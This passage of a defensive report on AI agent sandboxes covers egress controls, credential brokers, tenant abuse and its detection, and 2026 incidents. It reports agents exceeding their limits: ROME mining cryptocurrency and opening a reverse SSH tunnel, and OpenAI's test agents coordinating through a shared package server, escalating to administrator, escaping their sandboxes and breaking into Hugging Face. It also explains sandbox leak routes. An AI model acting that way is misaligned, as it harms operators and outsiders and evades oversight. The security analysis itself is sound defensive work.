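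*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw that the security startup AIR disclosed on 12 October 2026. Code in a Vercel sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would then contact a server the attacker chose and pass on information from the sandbox. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server itself, and checking the request more carefully would not have stopped the leak. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called it "a very hard leak to patch" and said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time and did not yet know how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

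In the graph, this flaw is an arrow from an approved server to the attacker's server, and Vercel's customers control neither server. Other platforms that pass encrypted connections through to servers of this kind might have the same flaw, though AIR demonstrated it only on Vercel. Vercel could filter out the certificates before they leave, but it would have to recognise them in traffic it does not normally decrypt.

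An allowlist may also fail to take effect. Anthropic publishes sandbox-runtime, an open-source tool that restricts an agent's files and network access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that early versions did not properly enforce the network limits if the policy listed no permitted domains. Users who wanted no network access were the most likely to leave the list empty, so the bug affected the strictest policies. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16. GitLab's remote agents use the same tool, and if it cannot start, the agent runs with no network limits unless an administrator has required the sandbox. That requirement checks only that a program with the right name is present, and GitLab acknowledges that a project with its own image controls which program that is.

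### Tools that run outside the sandbox

All these controls apply only to requests that start inside the sandbox. *Agent reaches the internet from outside the remote VM*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a setup where many of the agent's requests started elsewhere. The writer's company ran coding agents in remote virtual machines and filtered the machines' outgoing traffic. The filter covered the agent's terminal commands because they ran on the remote machine. But Cursor's built-in web search, page-fetching tool and MCP tools (outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools) sent their requests from somewhere else. The writer thought these requests came from the editor or from Cursor's own servers but was not sure which.

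An agent that puts a password into a search query or web address can therefore leak it without sending a packet through the filter. The leak doesn't appear in the firewall's log, even though the virtual machine and firewall are working correctly. A reply on the forum recommends registering the remote machine as a worker for Cursor's cloud agents, so that tool calls run there and the company's rules apply. The user would then have to replace the editor's chat window with a web dashboard or another interface. The original poster already knew of a command-line version that avoided the problem, but wanted to keep using the editor.

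An agent in one of Docker's local microVM sandboxes can also reach outside it by calling an MCP tool that the user has installed locally, because the tool runs on the user's machine with that machine's permissions. Dreadnode closed one such route by giving agents in its hosted evaluations a credential that cannot call the platform's web search. An operator that only rents out sandboxes cannot restrict tools this way when a customer's agent and tools run elsewhere, because it never sees the tool calls.

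### How a credential broker works

Any code in a sandbox can read any secret stored there. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* gives the example of an agent that downloads a private project using a web address that contains an access token. Git, the program that fetches the code, saves that address in a settings file. When the agent later runs the project's tests, any library they load can read the token and send it anywhere the sandbox can connect.

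A credential broker avoids this by adding the secret after the request has left the sandbox. Ghosh documents each step for Tracekit Box, an open-source system released in October 2026. The system runs each job in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card, and the only way out is a direct channel to programs on the host. A request to GitHub proceeds as follows.

1. The person starting the job gives the host a GitHub token and ties it to one exact site, api.github.com, and to one field of the request, the field that normally carries a password or token.
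2. The microVM receives a placeholder, a random string that is worthless anywhere else.
3. The agent's program sends its request with the placeholder in that field, and the request travels over the direct channel to a proxy on the host.
4. The proxy looks up the site's address and refuses private addresses, cloud metadata addresses and the host's own. It then asks a separate program, the signer, to approve and record the connection. The agent has no route to the signer.
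5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, so an attacker cannot switch the address in between. It also confirms that the program's opening message names the right site.
6. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token, and sends the request on to GitHub under new encryption.
7. When the reply arrives, the proxy removes any copy of the token from it, including copies in several common encodings, and passes the rest to the agent.

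If the program puts the placeholder in another field, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. If a site is not on the allowlist, the proxy asks the signer first and then waits up to two minutes for a person to approve the connection. It looks up the site's name only after approval, because the lookup alone could leak data.

Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real machine on 26 October. They took 28.5 seconds in total, including downloading the software image and starting the microVM. The checks covered the lack of a network card, the refusal of the metadata address, and the blocking of a misplaced token, with one representative case for each. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs to find what breaks. Across 15 targets, it produced nine findings, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh fixed all nine. In the most serious, an unusually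 written request could have carried the real token to a different site while the record showed only the approved one.

A bug of that kind defeats the purpose of a broker, so the proxy deserves the same scrutiny as the virtual machine monitor. The checks are also scripted, and nobody has yet told a capable agent to escape from Tracekit Box. Ghosh has not measured how much the proxy slows requests, and the first version runs Firecracker without its jailer.

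A broker stops an agent from copying a credential but not from using it. An agent that is allowed to write to a GitHub account through the broker can publish private code there. Tuttle recommends restricting an added credential to particular paths and methods, so that, for example, the agent can submit results to a service but cannot read other data from it. On Vercel, a rule that adds a credential only to certain requests still lets other requests reach the site without it, unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects everything else. E2B accepts a rule that covers every site ending in .com, but warns that the proxy would then send the credential to every matching site the sandbox contacted.

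The proxy's certificate authority needs protection too, because anyone who steals its private key could impersonate any site to programs that trust the authority. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox. Vercel also creates one per sandbox, while E2B generates one on each host. A stolen key would therefore put more sandboxes at risk on E2B, although the thief would also need to be able to intercept traffic between those sandboxes and the internet.

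### What platforms allow by default

Defaults matter because many customers never change them. The table gives the documented settings of six products in late 2026.

| Product and date | Outgoing access by default | How customers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel Sandbox, September | Open | Allow domains and address ranges; blocked ranges override allowed ones |
| E2B, November | Open | Allow domains and addresses, block addresses; allowed entries override blocked ones |
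| Dreadnode, December | Open for interactive sandboxes, closed for evaluation agents apart from the services they need | List permitted destinations; there is no block list |
| Cloudflare containers, November | Closed | Write a program that handles each outgoing request |
| GitLab remote agents, November | GitLab's own services and the local machine | Add domains, unless an administrator forbids it |
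| Docker local sandboxes, November | A default list that includes broad entries such as all of googleapis.com | Edit the list, or write rules for parts of a site |

Vercel, E2B and Dreadnode leave ordinary sandboxes open to the internet, while the coding services with their own agents, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, start with narrow access or none. One likely reason is that a company that supplies the agent knows which sites it needs. A company that rents out sandboxes would have to guess, and would break many customers' programs. Cloudflare also rents out sandboxes, but it starts them closed and customers have to open them.

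Similar settings can have opposite effects on different platforms. If a customer both allows and blocks the same address, Vercel blocks it and E2B allows it. An empty policy on Vercel stops all traffic. On E2B, sending an empty update to a running sandbox clears every rule and restores open access. On Dreadnode, leaving the list out keeps the open default, but including an empty list restricts the sandbox to the platform's own services. Customers who switch platforms should therefore test their rules by trying to reach a forbidden site.

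Platforms also differ in who may change the rules. On Dreadnode, anyone who can write a task can widen that task's access up to whatever the deployment permits, so a workspace administrator cannot use the setting to limit the access of colleagues' tasks. On GitLab, administrators can stop individual projects from adding domains.

Traffic can enter a sandbox as well as leave it. E2B gives services inside a sandbox public web addresses so that, for example, a customer can view a website the agent is building. Dreadnode explains that, by default, anyone who knows such an address can send requests to it. A careless customer can let outsiders run code this way, as one of Modal's customers did before the July incident. Inbound access can also leak data from a sandbox barred from opening outgoing connections, because an outsider can request a file and receive it in the reply. Dreadnode blocks anonymous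 requests to its evaluation tasks and lets in only the agent paired with each task.

Previews also pose a risk to the people who view them. If a company shows a page from a sandbox under its own web address, the page runs in the visitor's browser with access to the company's cookies, which may keep the visitor logged in. Cloudflare advises serving previews from a separate domain that the company uses only for previews.

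### What strict egress costs

Cutting off the network makes many tasks impossible. According to Tuttle, an agent may need to copy a code repository, install a library, call a model, query a database and upload the result. How much a stricter policy interferes with the agent's work depends mainly on whether the operator can predict where the agent will connect.

Installing packages is the most predictable reason for a sandbox to need network access. A mirror with the common packages lets most installations succeed, but the operator has to store them and keep them current, and an out-of-date mirror delays security fixes. If an agent discovers mid-task that it needs a package the mirror lacks, the task fails unless the mirror may fetch it, which reopens the route to the registry. An operator can instead open the network for setup and close it before untrusted code runs, as Codex does. Vercel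 also suggests reopening it briefly for the results. This approach suits tasks whose needs are clear at the start. However, installation can run code from a package's author, so an operator should keep secrets and private files out of the sandbox until setup is over.

Human approval handles exceptions but scales badly. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tasks a day, 5% of them need one unlisted site, and a person takes a minute to judge each request. Reviewing the 500 requests would take more than eight hours a day. The requests would also arrive at all hours, and in Tracekit Box each one fails if nobody answers within two minutes. Reviewers with that many requests might well start approving them without much thought.

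Access to documentation is harder to restrict than access to packages because documentation is spread over so many sites. An operator can provide a search service that returns text, so the agent never connects to the sites itself. The agent's queries can still carry secrets out of the sandbox, and the pages it receives may contain planted instructions. A local copy of the documentation removes the outgoing route but goes out of date. Read-only access to the web still lets data out, because the agent can put data in the address of a page it requests, just as it can in a package name.

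Allowlists work worst for web browsing, because the agent can't know its destinations in advance and a single page may load parts from many domains. A proxy that reads the traffic handles unknown sites better but breaks some programs. Some of these accept only a particular certificate and so reject the proxy's. Others keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities. According to E2B, Python's Requests library and Node.js, both widely used, may fail for this reason until the customer configures them. Tracekit Box refuses connections that encrypt the site's name, which can affect Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome.

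Blocked connections also waste an agent's time when they don't look blocked. E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can read the site's name, so a program may report success although nothing has reached the destination. If a customer blocks every name server but leaves the sandbox's settings unchanged, each lookup takes 20 to 40 seconds to fail, so an agent that tried 30 names would wait 10 to 20 minutes. On Dreadnode's self-hosted version, a blocked name fails at once, but a connection to a blocked address hangs until the program times out.

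An operator that needs to support browsing can use two sandboxes. One has wide internet access but no private files or credentials. It passes the text of web pages to the other, which holds the customer's code and has no internet access of its own. Instructions planted in a page can still mislead the agent that works on the code, but that agent would have no direct way to send the code out as long as the browsing sandbox lets it only choose among links already on the page. Those choices could still leak a little information, and browsing is much less useful when the agent cannot type its own search terms or fill in forms.

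## How can tenants abuse a platform without breaking out, and what limits them?

A tenant who stays inside the sandbox and follows every network rule can still do a lot of harm to other tenants, the operator and outsiders.

### Crowding out the neighbours

Sandboxes on one host share its processors, memory, disk and network link. A program that keeps thousands of processes busy leaves less processor time for other tenants. If it fills the memory, the host's kernel may start killing processes, including those of other tenants. Constant writing to disk slows other tenants' disk access, and heavy network traffic delays their downloads.

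The usual defence is a hard quota, which caps one sandbox's use of a resource even when the host has spare capacity. Control groups enforce these quotas for containers, and a microVM starts with a fixed amount of memory and number of virtual processors.

Sandboxes that stay within their individual quotas can still exhaust a host together, because operators often promise more resources than their hosts have, as Amazon did with Lambda. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One group of about 160 machines has roughly 250 TB of memory and runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once, or about 0.66 GB each. The paper's sample request sets a limit of 4 GB. If every sandbox used that much, the group would need about 1,520 TB, six times what it has.

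DeepSeek's software makes memory go further by sharing and reclaiming it between sandboxes, but many sandboxes could still exhaust a host together while each stayed under its own quota. This can happen without a hostile customer. Huang and colleagues list resource exhaustion among the things their own company's agents may do. Starting new sandboxes can also interfere with those already running, because copying the new sandboxes' disk images uses the same disks. In one test, copying whole images in advance made a job take 1.7 times as long as loading the data on demand.

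Quotas also don't limit resources that nobody thought to count. Containers on one host share the kernel's internal tables, such as its list of open network connections, and a program could fill one while using little memory or processor time. Wang and Zheng exclude such attacks from those Sandlock defends against and recommend a microVM for hostile tenants. A microVM has its own kernel tables, but its traffic still passes through the host's tables.

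### Mining at someone else's expense

Mining a cryptocurrency means doing long calculations in return for newly issued coins. On rented processors, the computing usually costs more than the coins are worth. Mining becomes profitable on free accounts, because the platform pays for the computing.

Netlify, a company that builds and hosts websites, analysed one such campaign in December 2024. The miners had used free computing from several companies, probably since July 2021. Their seven known wallets had received about $6,500 in total. Netlify estimated that the campaign cost the victims $20,000 to $30,000 in computing for each month it was active, while the miners paid close to nothing for computing.

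Three active months at that rate would have cost the victims $60,000 to $90,000, or about $9 to $14 for every dollar mined. Because the victims paid, the miners had no reason to care about the waste. Netlify roughly estimated the monthly cost from wallet activity, and the true ratio could be higher because the campaign was probably active for more than three months.

Such a small return also means that a small obstacle could have made the campaign unprofitable. The miners signed up with about 3,200 email addresses. If those accounts had earned the entire $6,500, each would have brought in about $2, so a $5 charge per account would have caused a loss, provided the miners had to pay it with their own money.

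An earlier operation, PURPLEURCHIN, used even more computing for each dollar it earned. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, a report for the security company Sysdig, estimated that earning $137 would take about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing, or about $750 for every dollar earned. The estimate uses the price a customer would have paid, so GitHub's actual cost was probably lower. Morin points out that honest customers eventually pay for such abuse through higher prices, and perhaps get slower service too.

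Sysdig found about 3,000 PurpleUrchin accounts in October 2022. Less than three months later, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* put the number above 130,000, most of them on the application-hosting service Heroku. A platform operator that finds a few thousand linked accounts may therefore have found only a small part of the group's activity. At its peak, the group's software created three to five GitHub accounts a minute and solved image CAPTCHAs automatically. Some accounts had unpaid bills, the largest about $190, which suggests that the group used fake or stolen cards.

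Tenants can also get free access through a platform's partners. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes miners who enrolled in free online courses because the courses included access to Google's cloud.

### Stolen model use and Stripe's figures

People also steal access to AI models from operators that include it with their service. Every request costs the operator money, and thieves can easily resell the access. In Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, the transcript of an April 2026 talk, Jacob Witt of the coding tool Cursor says that a request to an agent used to cost two or three cents but can cost $100 now that agents work for 20 or 30 minutes at a time. At one point, Cursor was spending about as much on free trials as on some groups of paying customers, or more. It started requiring a credit card for trials and later ended them, though it kept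 a much smaller free plan.

Some of this abuse exploited a billing rule that a security review of the sandbox would not have flagged. Cursor did not charge for requests that ended in an error, and it treated a cancelled request as an error. Users learned to let the agent write all the code and then cancel just before the request finished, so they kept the code without paying.

In May 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking* (Roberts, 2026) reported that thieves account for one in six new sign-ups at AI companies. The figure comes from Stripe, which processes payments for many of those companies. Stripe's own announcement (Stripe, 2026) attributes one in six *attempted* sign-ups at AI services on its network to "a bad actor". In the April talk, Stripe had put the share at 14% of new accounts, counting only people suspected of opening several accounts. A month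 later, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch) gave a figure of more than one in six for the same kind of abuse.

Stripe's growth figures differ more widely. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report 6.2 times as many abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. The later announcement says trial abuse had more than doubled in six months. In Every's interview *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, a Stripe executive says it had quadrupled in six months. Different dates and definitions may explain the gap, but they make it hard to know how fast the problem is growing.

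All these numbers come from Stripe, which sells a product to stop this abuse and decides which sign-ups count as abusive. It published the one-in-six figure in the same announcement that extended that product, Radar, from fraud detection to this kind of abuse. Lin and Wang estimate that blocking 550,000 trials saved four AI companies $4.4 million, or $8 per trial, but nobody can observe what the blocked users would have done. Cursor's experience and the thousands of accounts in the two mining cases show that the problem is real, but the exact share of sign-ups that are abusive remains uncertain.

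Even if the figure is right, the share of customers who are criminals could be much smaller than one in six, because one person can open many accounts. Stripe mentions a single user who opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company. If that company also had 430,000 honest sign-ups, that user alone would account for one in six of its sign-ups.

### Harm to outsiders, and how it comes back

A sandbox can also be used to attack people outside the platform. A tenant can send spam, scan other people's machines for weaknesses, or scrape websites that forbid automated copying. Someone else can relay an attack through a sandbox to hide its origin, as the rogue agent did in July through the access point that a Modal customer had left open.

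Phishing pages imitate familiar login pages to collect passwords. They need only a public web address, so restrictions on outgoing traffic may not affect them. Bacsai (2021), in *Fishing phishers*, describes the problem at CodeSandbox, an online code editor that gave every project a shareable address. A scan of about 10 million projects automatically deleted 240,000 of them (2.4%) and marked another 40,000 as suspicious. Some people who contacted the company had already typed their passwords into one of these pages.

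This kind of abuse can also harm other tenants, because sandboxes usually share a small number of public IP addresses. A gateway replaces each sandbox's private address with one of these shared addresses before passing its traffic to the internet. Only the shared address is visible to a website under attack, so the website blocks it, and the address may also end up on a blocklist that thousands of other sites use. Honest agents behind the same address then get error messages or puzzles they can't solve.

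Even rare abuse can affect many addresses. If 200 sessions a day leave through one address and one session in 1,000 is abusive, the address has an 18% chance of carrying at least one abusive session that day. With 1,000 sessions, the chance rises to 63%. These figures assume that abusive sessions are spread randomly. One person may run many of them, which would concentrate the damage on fewer addresses if the operator assigned each account a fixed address.

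Operators can limit the damage by using separate addresses for new and established accounts, or by giving large customers their own addresses. But honest newcomers then share addresses with most of the abusers. If an operator switches to new addresses whenever the old ones are blocked, websites may block its entire address range.

Domain names have a similar problem. If all preview pages share a domain, enough phishing pages could lead browsers to show warnings on every preview. A separate preview domain keeps the warnings off the operator's main website, but they would still appear on customers' legitimate previews.

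### The ROME agent

Mining can happen even when nobody wants the coins. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, disclosed one such incident, which gained wide attention in March 2026 through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that works as an agent.

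Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs recorded the model starting the actions that caused it. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to the training job. In one case, it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control another computer remotely. A firewall normally stops outsiders from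 connecting in, but with a reverse tunnel the inside machine makes the connection, and commands can then travel back through it.

According to the paper, the prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The team thinks the behaviour emerged as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. That is plausible, but the published account doesn't discuss whether something the agent read, such as a downloaded file, might have suggested mining. It also gives no amounts for the coins or the lost computing time, and doesn't identify who controlled the machine at the other end of the tunnel.

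An agent can mine on its assigned GPUs and make an outgoing connection without breaking any isolation boundary, although the headline's "freed itself" suggests a break-out and the paper describes the behaviour as outside the intended sandbox. The team's sandbox software includes network rules for each sandbox, but it is unclear whether those rules were inactive at the time or were active but allowed the tunnel.

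If the team's explanation is right, ROME is a case of platform abuse without a hostile customer, and a credit card check would not have stopped it. The firewall detected the abuse because it was outside the agent's control. Finding the cause also required the agent's logs, which companies that only rent out sandboxes generally don't have.

### Limits on use

Each control stops some kinds of abuse and leaves others almost untouched.

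| Control | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard quotas | One sandbox starving its neighbours | Many sandboxes that each stay under their quota |
| Time limits | Forgotten and runaway sandboxes | Short jobs that someone repeats many times |
| Limits on simultaneous sandboxes and new starts | Large attacks from one account | One person with many accounts |
| Prepayment and spending caps | Unpaid bills and unprofitable mining | Stolen cards, and harm that costs little to cause |
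| Blocked mail ports | Spam that goes straight to mail servers | Spam through web services and messaging apps |
| Payment and identity checks | Cheap mass sign-ups | Borrowed identities, and honest customers' agents |
| Behavioural detection | Recognisable patterns such as scanning | Abuse that resembles ordinary work |
| A fast stop | Harm after someone notices | Harm before anyone notices |

Time limits work best against sandboxes that nobody is using. In DeepSeek's sample request, the platform reclaims a sandbox after 300 seconds without activity, but a mining program is never idle. A limit on total running time would eventually stop a miner that runs continuously, but many of the miners in Netlify's case ran for only 10 or 15 minutes at a time. An operator therefore also needs to track each account's total use over days or weeks.

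Concurrency limits determine how large an attack can become before anyone reacts. Suppose an attacker makes each sandbox send 10 requests a second to a victim's website, and the operator takes 10 minutes to notice. An account with 50,000 sandboxes would send 300 million requests, while one with 100 sandboxes would send 600,000. Limiting how fast an account can start new sandboxes also helps. Daytona offers special arrangements to customers who need more than 300 new sandboxes a minute, according to its *Rate Limits*. At 300 a minute, starting 50,000 would take nearly three hours.

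Many operators raise their limits as they learn more about a customer. On Daytona, an account with only a verified email address can use 10 virtual processors at once. Linking a credit card and paying $25 in advance raises the limit to 100. A $500 payment raises it to 250, and $2,000 every 30 days raises it to 500. Daytona deducts usage from the prepaid balance, so customers can't easily run up a large debt and disappear.

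The network rules follow the same tiers. According to Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)*, accounts in the two lowest tiers can reach only a long list of "essential services", while the two highest have full internet access by default. Someone who wants to scan the internet would have to pay $500 first. But the essential services include the messaging app Telegram and several domains where anyone can host a website, so a low-tier account could still send messages to strangers or exchange data with a server it controls.

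Spending caps also protect honest customers by limiting the bill if someone steals their access key or their agent gets stuck in a loop. A cap that takes effect in the middle of a long task may destroy work, so the operator can warn the customer in advance and pause the sandbox when spending reaches the cap. Caps do little against phishing, because one small sandbox that costs a few cents can collect hundreds of passwords.

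Blocking outbound connections to port 25 stops a sandbox from delivering spam directly, because mail servers accept messages from each other on that port. The block takes little effort and harms few customers, since hardly any coding agent needs the port. A sandbox can still send spam through a commercial mail service over an ordinary web connection, but that service has its own reasons to stop the sender.

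### One person, many accounts

Per-account limits are weak if accounts are easy to get. If an operator gave each new account free credit and 10 processors, the 3,200 sign-ups in the Netlify case could have used 32,000 processors, 64 times as many as Daytona's highest standard tier allows. The problem is easier to solve within a single organisation. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent with the necessary permission can create subprojects, but their combined use counts toward the parent project's quota. Accounts that a stranger opens under thousands of names have no parent project whose quota could limit their combined use.

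Operators look for links between accounts. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* explains that each account may look clean on its own, but shared details reveal which accounts belong together. In Netlify's case, the 3,200 addresses came from only 46 mailboxes. Many mail services let users add text after a plus sign and still receive the message, so an operator that ignored the added text would have seen 46 customers. About three-quarters of the sign-ups came from cloud providers' networks, which is unusual for people opening accounts at home.

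Other useful details include the rate of sign-ups from one IP address or network, the payment card, and a device fingerprint, which is a set of hardware and browser characteristics that stays the same when someone changes their email address. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* recommends combining several of these. PURPLEURCHIN's operators got around some of these checks by automating a real web browser and connecting through a different VPN server each time.

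Signs of automation are also becoming less useful for spotting abuse. Until recently, an operator could treat a program that filled in its sign-up form as suspicious. Stripe now offers a service that lets customers' agents sign up for hosting and pay for it, and announced it alongside the tools for blocking fake sign-ups. Operators increasingly need to find out whether someone accepts responsibility for the agent opening an account.

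Payment and identity checks make each new account harder to open. A card check takes an honest customer a minute, but someone who wants 3,000 accounts needs 3,000 cards or a way to reuse cards. Stolen cards get around this, as PURPLEURCHIN's unpaid bills suggest. Checking a phone number or an identity document adds a further obstacle. An older version of Daytona's rules required a verified phone number and business email for the third tier, but the current version mentions only the $500 payment.

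An abuser can also hire someone else to pass the check. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 paid tasks on a website where AI agents can hire people, and found offers involving credential fraud and the use of another person's identity. An operator that checks a passport would learn a real person's name, but that person would have little to do with what happens in the sandbox. The check may still be worthwhile if paying that person costs more than the abuse would earn.

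### Why most alarms are false

Behavioural detection means monitoring what a sandbox does after it starts. Full processor use for hours may indicate mining, and connections to thousands of unrelated addresses may indicate scanning. But compiling a large program also keeps processors busy, and an agent researching a topic may contact hundreds of websites. PURPLEURCHIN sent its mining traffic through its own relay server, so checking its connections against a list of known mining services would not have caught it.

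Because abuse is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 sessions are abusive, a detector that catches 95% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 950 abusive sessions and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Abusive sessions | Honest sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
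| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. If the operator closed every flagged session automatically, it would interrupt more than ten honest customers for each abuser it stopped. Having people check every flag would take 365 hours at two minutes each, the time Bacsai allowed for reviewing a suspicious project. A platform that handles a million sessions every day would therefore need at least 46 reviewers working eight-hour days.

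Stripe, by contrast, reports that its model is right 95% of the time when it flags a free trial as fraudulent. Both figures can be true, because the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the abuse is. If one in six of a million sign-ups were abusive, the detector in the example would flag about 158,333 abusive sign-ups and 8,333 honest ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. An operator shouldn't expect a tool that works well at sign-up to be as reliable when it monitors the sessions of customers who have already passed that check.

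A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the operator runs it only on flagged sessions, and it confirms 90% of the abusive ones and 1% of the honest ones. That leaves 855 abusive sessions and about 100 honest ones, so almost 90% of the remaining flags are right. However, the two tests together miss 145 of the original 1,000 abusive sessions. If both tests rely on high processor use, they will often be wrong about the same customers, and the improvement will be much smaller.

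CodeSandbox originally scanned each project only once, just after its creation, so a phisher could add the fake login page later. Scanning after every change closed that gap but greatly increased the work. Bacsai eventually had the system scan a project when somebody opened it, and only if its code or the list of suspicious patterns had changed since the last scan. The check took 50 to 200 milliseconds, fast enough to warn visitors before they could type a password.

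### Stopping abuse quickly

Detection limits harm only if the operator can act on it in time. Stripe's head of data and AI, Emily Sands, told Roberts that thieves use agents to use up stolen AI credit within minutes, before a fraud analyst could investigate. An operator therefore needs to respond automatically to at least some alarms.

To stop an abusive tenant, the operator has to shut down the whole account, because if it ends only one sandbox, the tenant's software may immediately start another. The control plane should end all the account's sandboxes, refuse to start new ones, disable the account's access keys and close the sandboxes' public web addresses. The operator needs to test this regularly under heavy load, since an attack that uses up the platform's capacity could also delay the command to stop it.

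Because false alarms are common, it makes sense for an operator to start with measures it can undo, such as limiting a suspicious sandbox's processor use, blocking connections to new destinations, or asking the customer for a payment card. Pausing a virtual machine and saving its memory stops the abuse while preserving the customer's work and any evidence of abuse. But even a pause can break a live connection or make the customer miss a deadline. An operator might reserve immediate suspension for clear cases, such as an ongoing attack on a third party.

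### The burden on honest users

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, customers who use many sandboxes would often trigger false alarms. If flags occurred independently, a customer who ran 100 honest sessions would have a 63% chance of at least one. The Daytona customer that runs almost 850,000 sandboxes a day would get about 8,500 daily. Operators can reduce false alarms by judging an account's behaviour over time and by agreeing in advance on what counts as normal work for a large customer. They would still have to watch for stolen access keys, because a thief would inherit the customer's good reputation.

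Checks at sign-up also exclude legitimate users. Virtual cards, which have temporary numbers, are popular with fraudsters, but Every quotes Sands as saying that they make up about 15% of legitimate card payments at AI companies, and a ban would affect those payments too. Requiring any card at all shuts out people who don't have one. Blocking sign-ups from cloud networks would have stopped most of the accounts in the Netlify case, but it would also turn away developers who work on remote machines.

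Complaints are a poor guide to how many honest people a rule affects. After Cursor stopped making cancelled requests free, convincing protests filled its forum for two days, and the company almost reversed the decision. It then concluded that most of the protests came from bots and people who had been exploiting the free requests. Some complaints may still have been genuine, and Cursor had a financial reason to doubt them, having just closed a costly loophole. Reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts would give a better estimate.

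More thorough abuse detection usually means less privacy. An operator can measure processor use and count connections without reading a tenant's files, but scanning for phishing pages requires access to the code or to screenshots of the pages, and checking encrypted web requests requires decrypting them. A company whose main asset is its source code may choose another provider to avoid giving that access. Confidential virtual machines make this tradeoff harder because they protect tenants from a dishonest operator by preventing any operator from reading tenant memory, even to scan it for abuse.

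Sharing information between companies helps catch people who move from one free trial to the next, but it also spreads mistakes. Bakouch explains that when Radar detects a stolen card at one business, it flags the IP address and device across Stripe's network. Someone who shares that address through an employer or a VPN could face extra checks at companies they have never dealt with, and might not know whom to ask for a correction. Operators can reduce this risk by letting old flags expire, giving less weight to widely shared addresses, and having a person review appeals.

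## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, and later into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. All the amplifiers played a part in the incident, which is unusually well documented. OpenAI has published a technical report with a dated list of what its agents did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account, written before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside view in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. METR accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine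 and could remove non-public details.

### The package server

OpenAI's research platform gave each training or test run its own container. The containers in this incident had no direct internet access. Agents fetched the software packages they needed from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Some runs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

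Many runs shared the same Artifactory credential by design, and METR points out that Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another. An agent that could install packages could therefore see what other agents were fetching and leave something for them to find.

The first messages came from ordinary training tasks rather than hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential already let them write to the server, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

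The egress topology connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, because the Artifactory mirror stored what sandboxes uploaded. In July, about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages through it, which makes about 1.4 million (1,200 × 1,199) possible pairs of sender and receiver.

By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by information from the message board. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run used the web cache to find six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, which was platform abuse that required no escape. OpenAI has no evidence that this relay contributed to the July break-in.

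The next step came during ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs it without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most a model can do. On 26 June, agents used another flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential, then installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. This was already an escape, even though their containers were intact, because they now controlled a machine outside their sandboxes. Many other runs depended on that machine, so the blast radius was also large.

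A security tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning of the research network. The staff on duty traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. They advised that the test could continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

### Outage, repair and return

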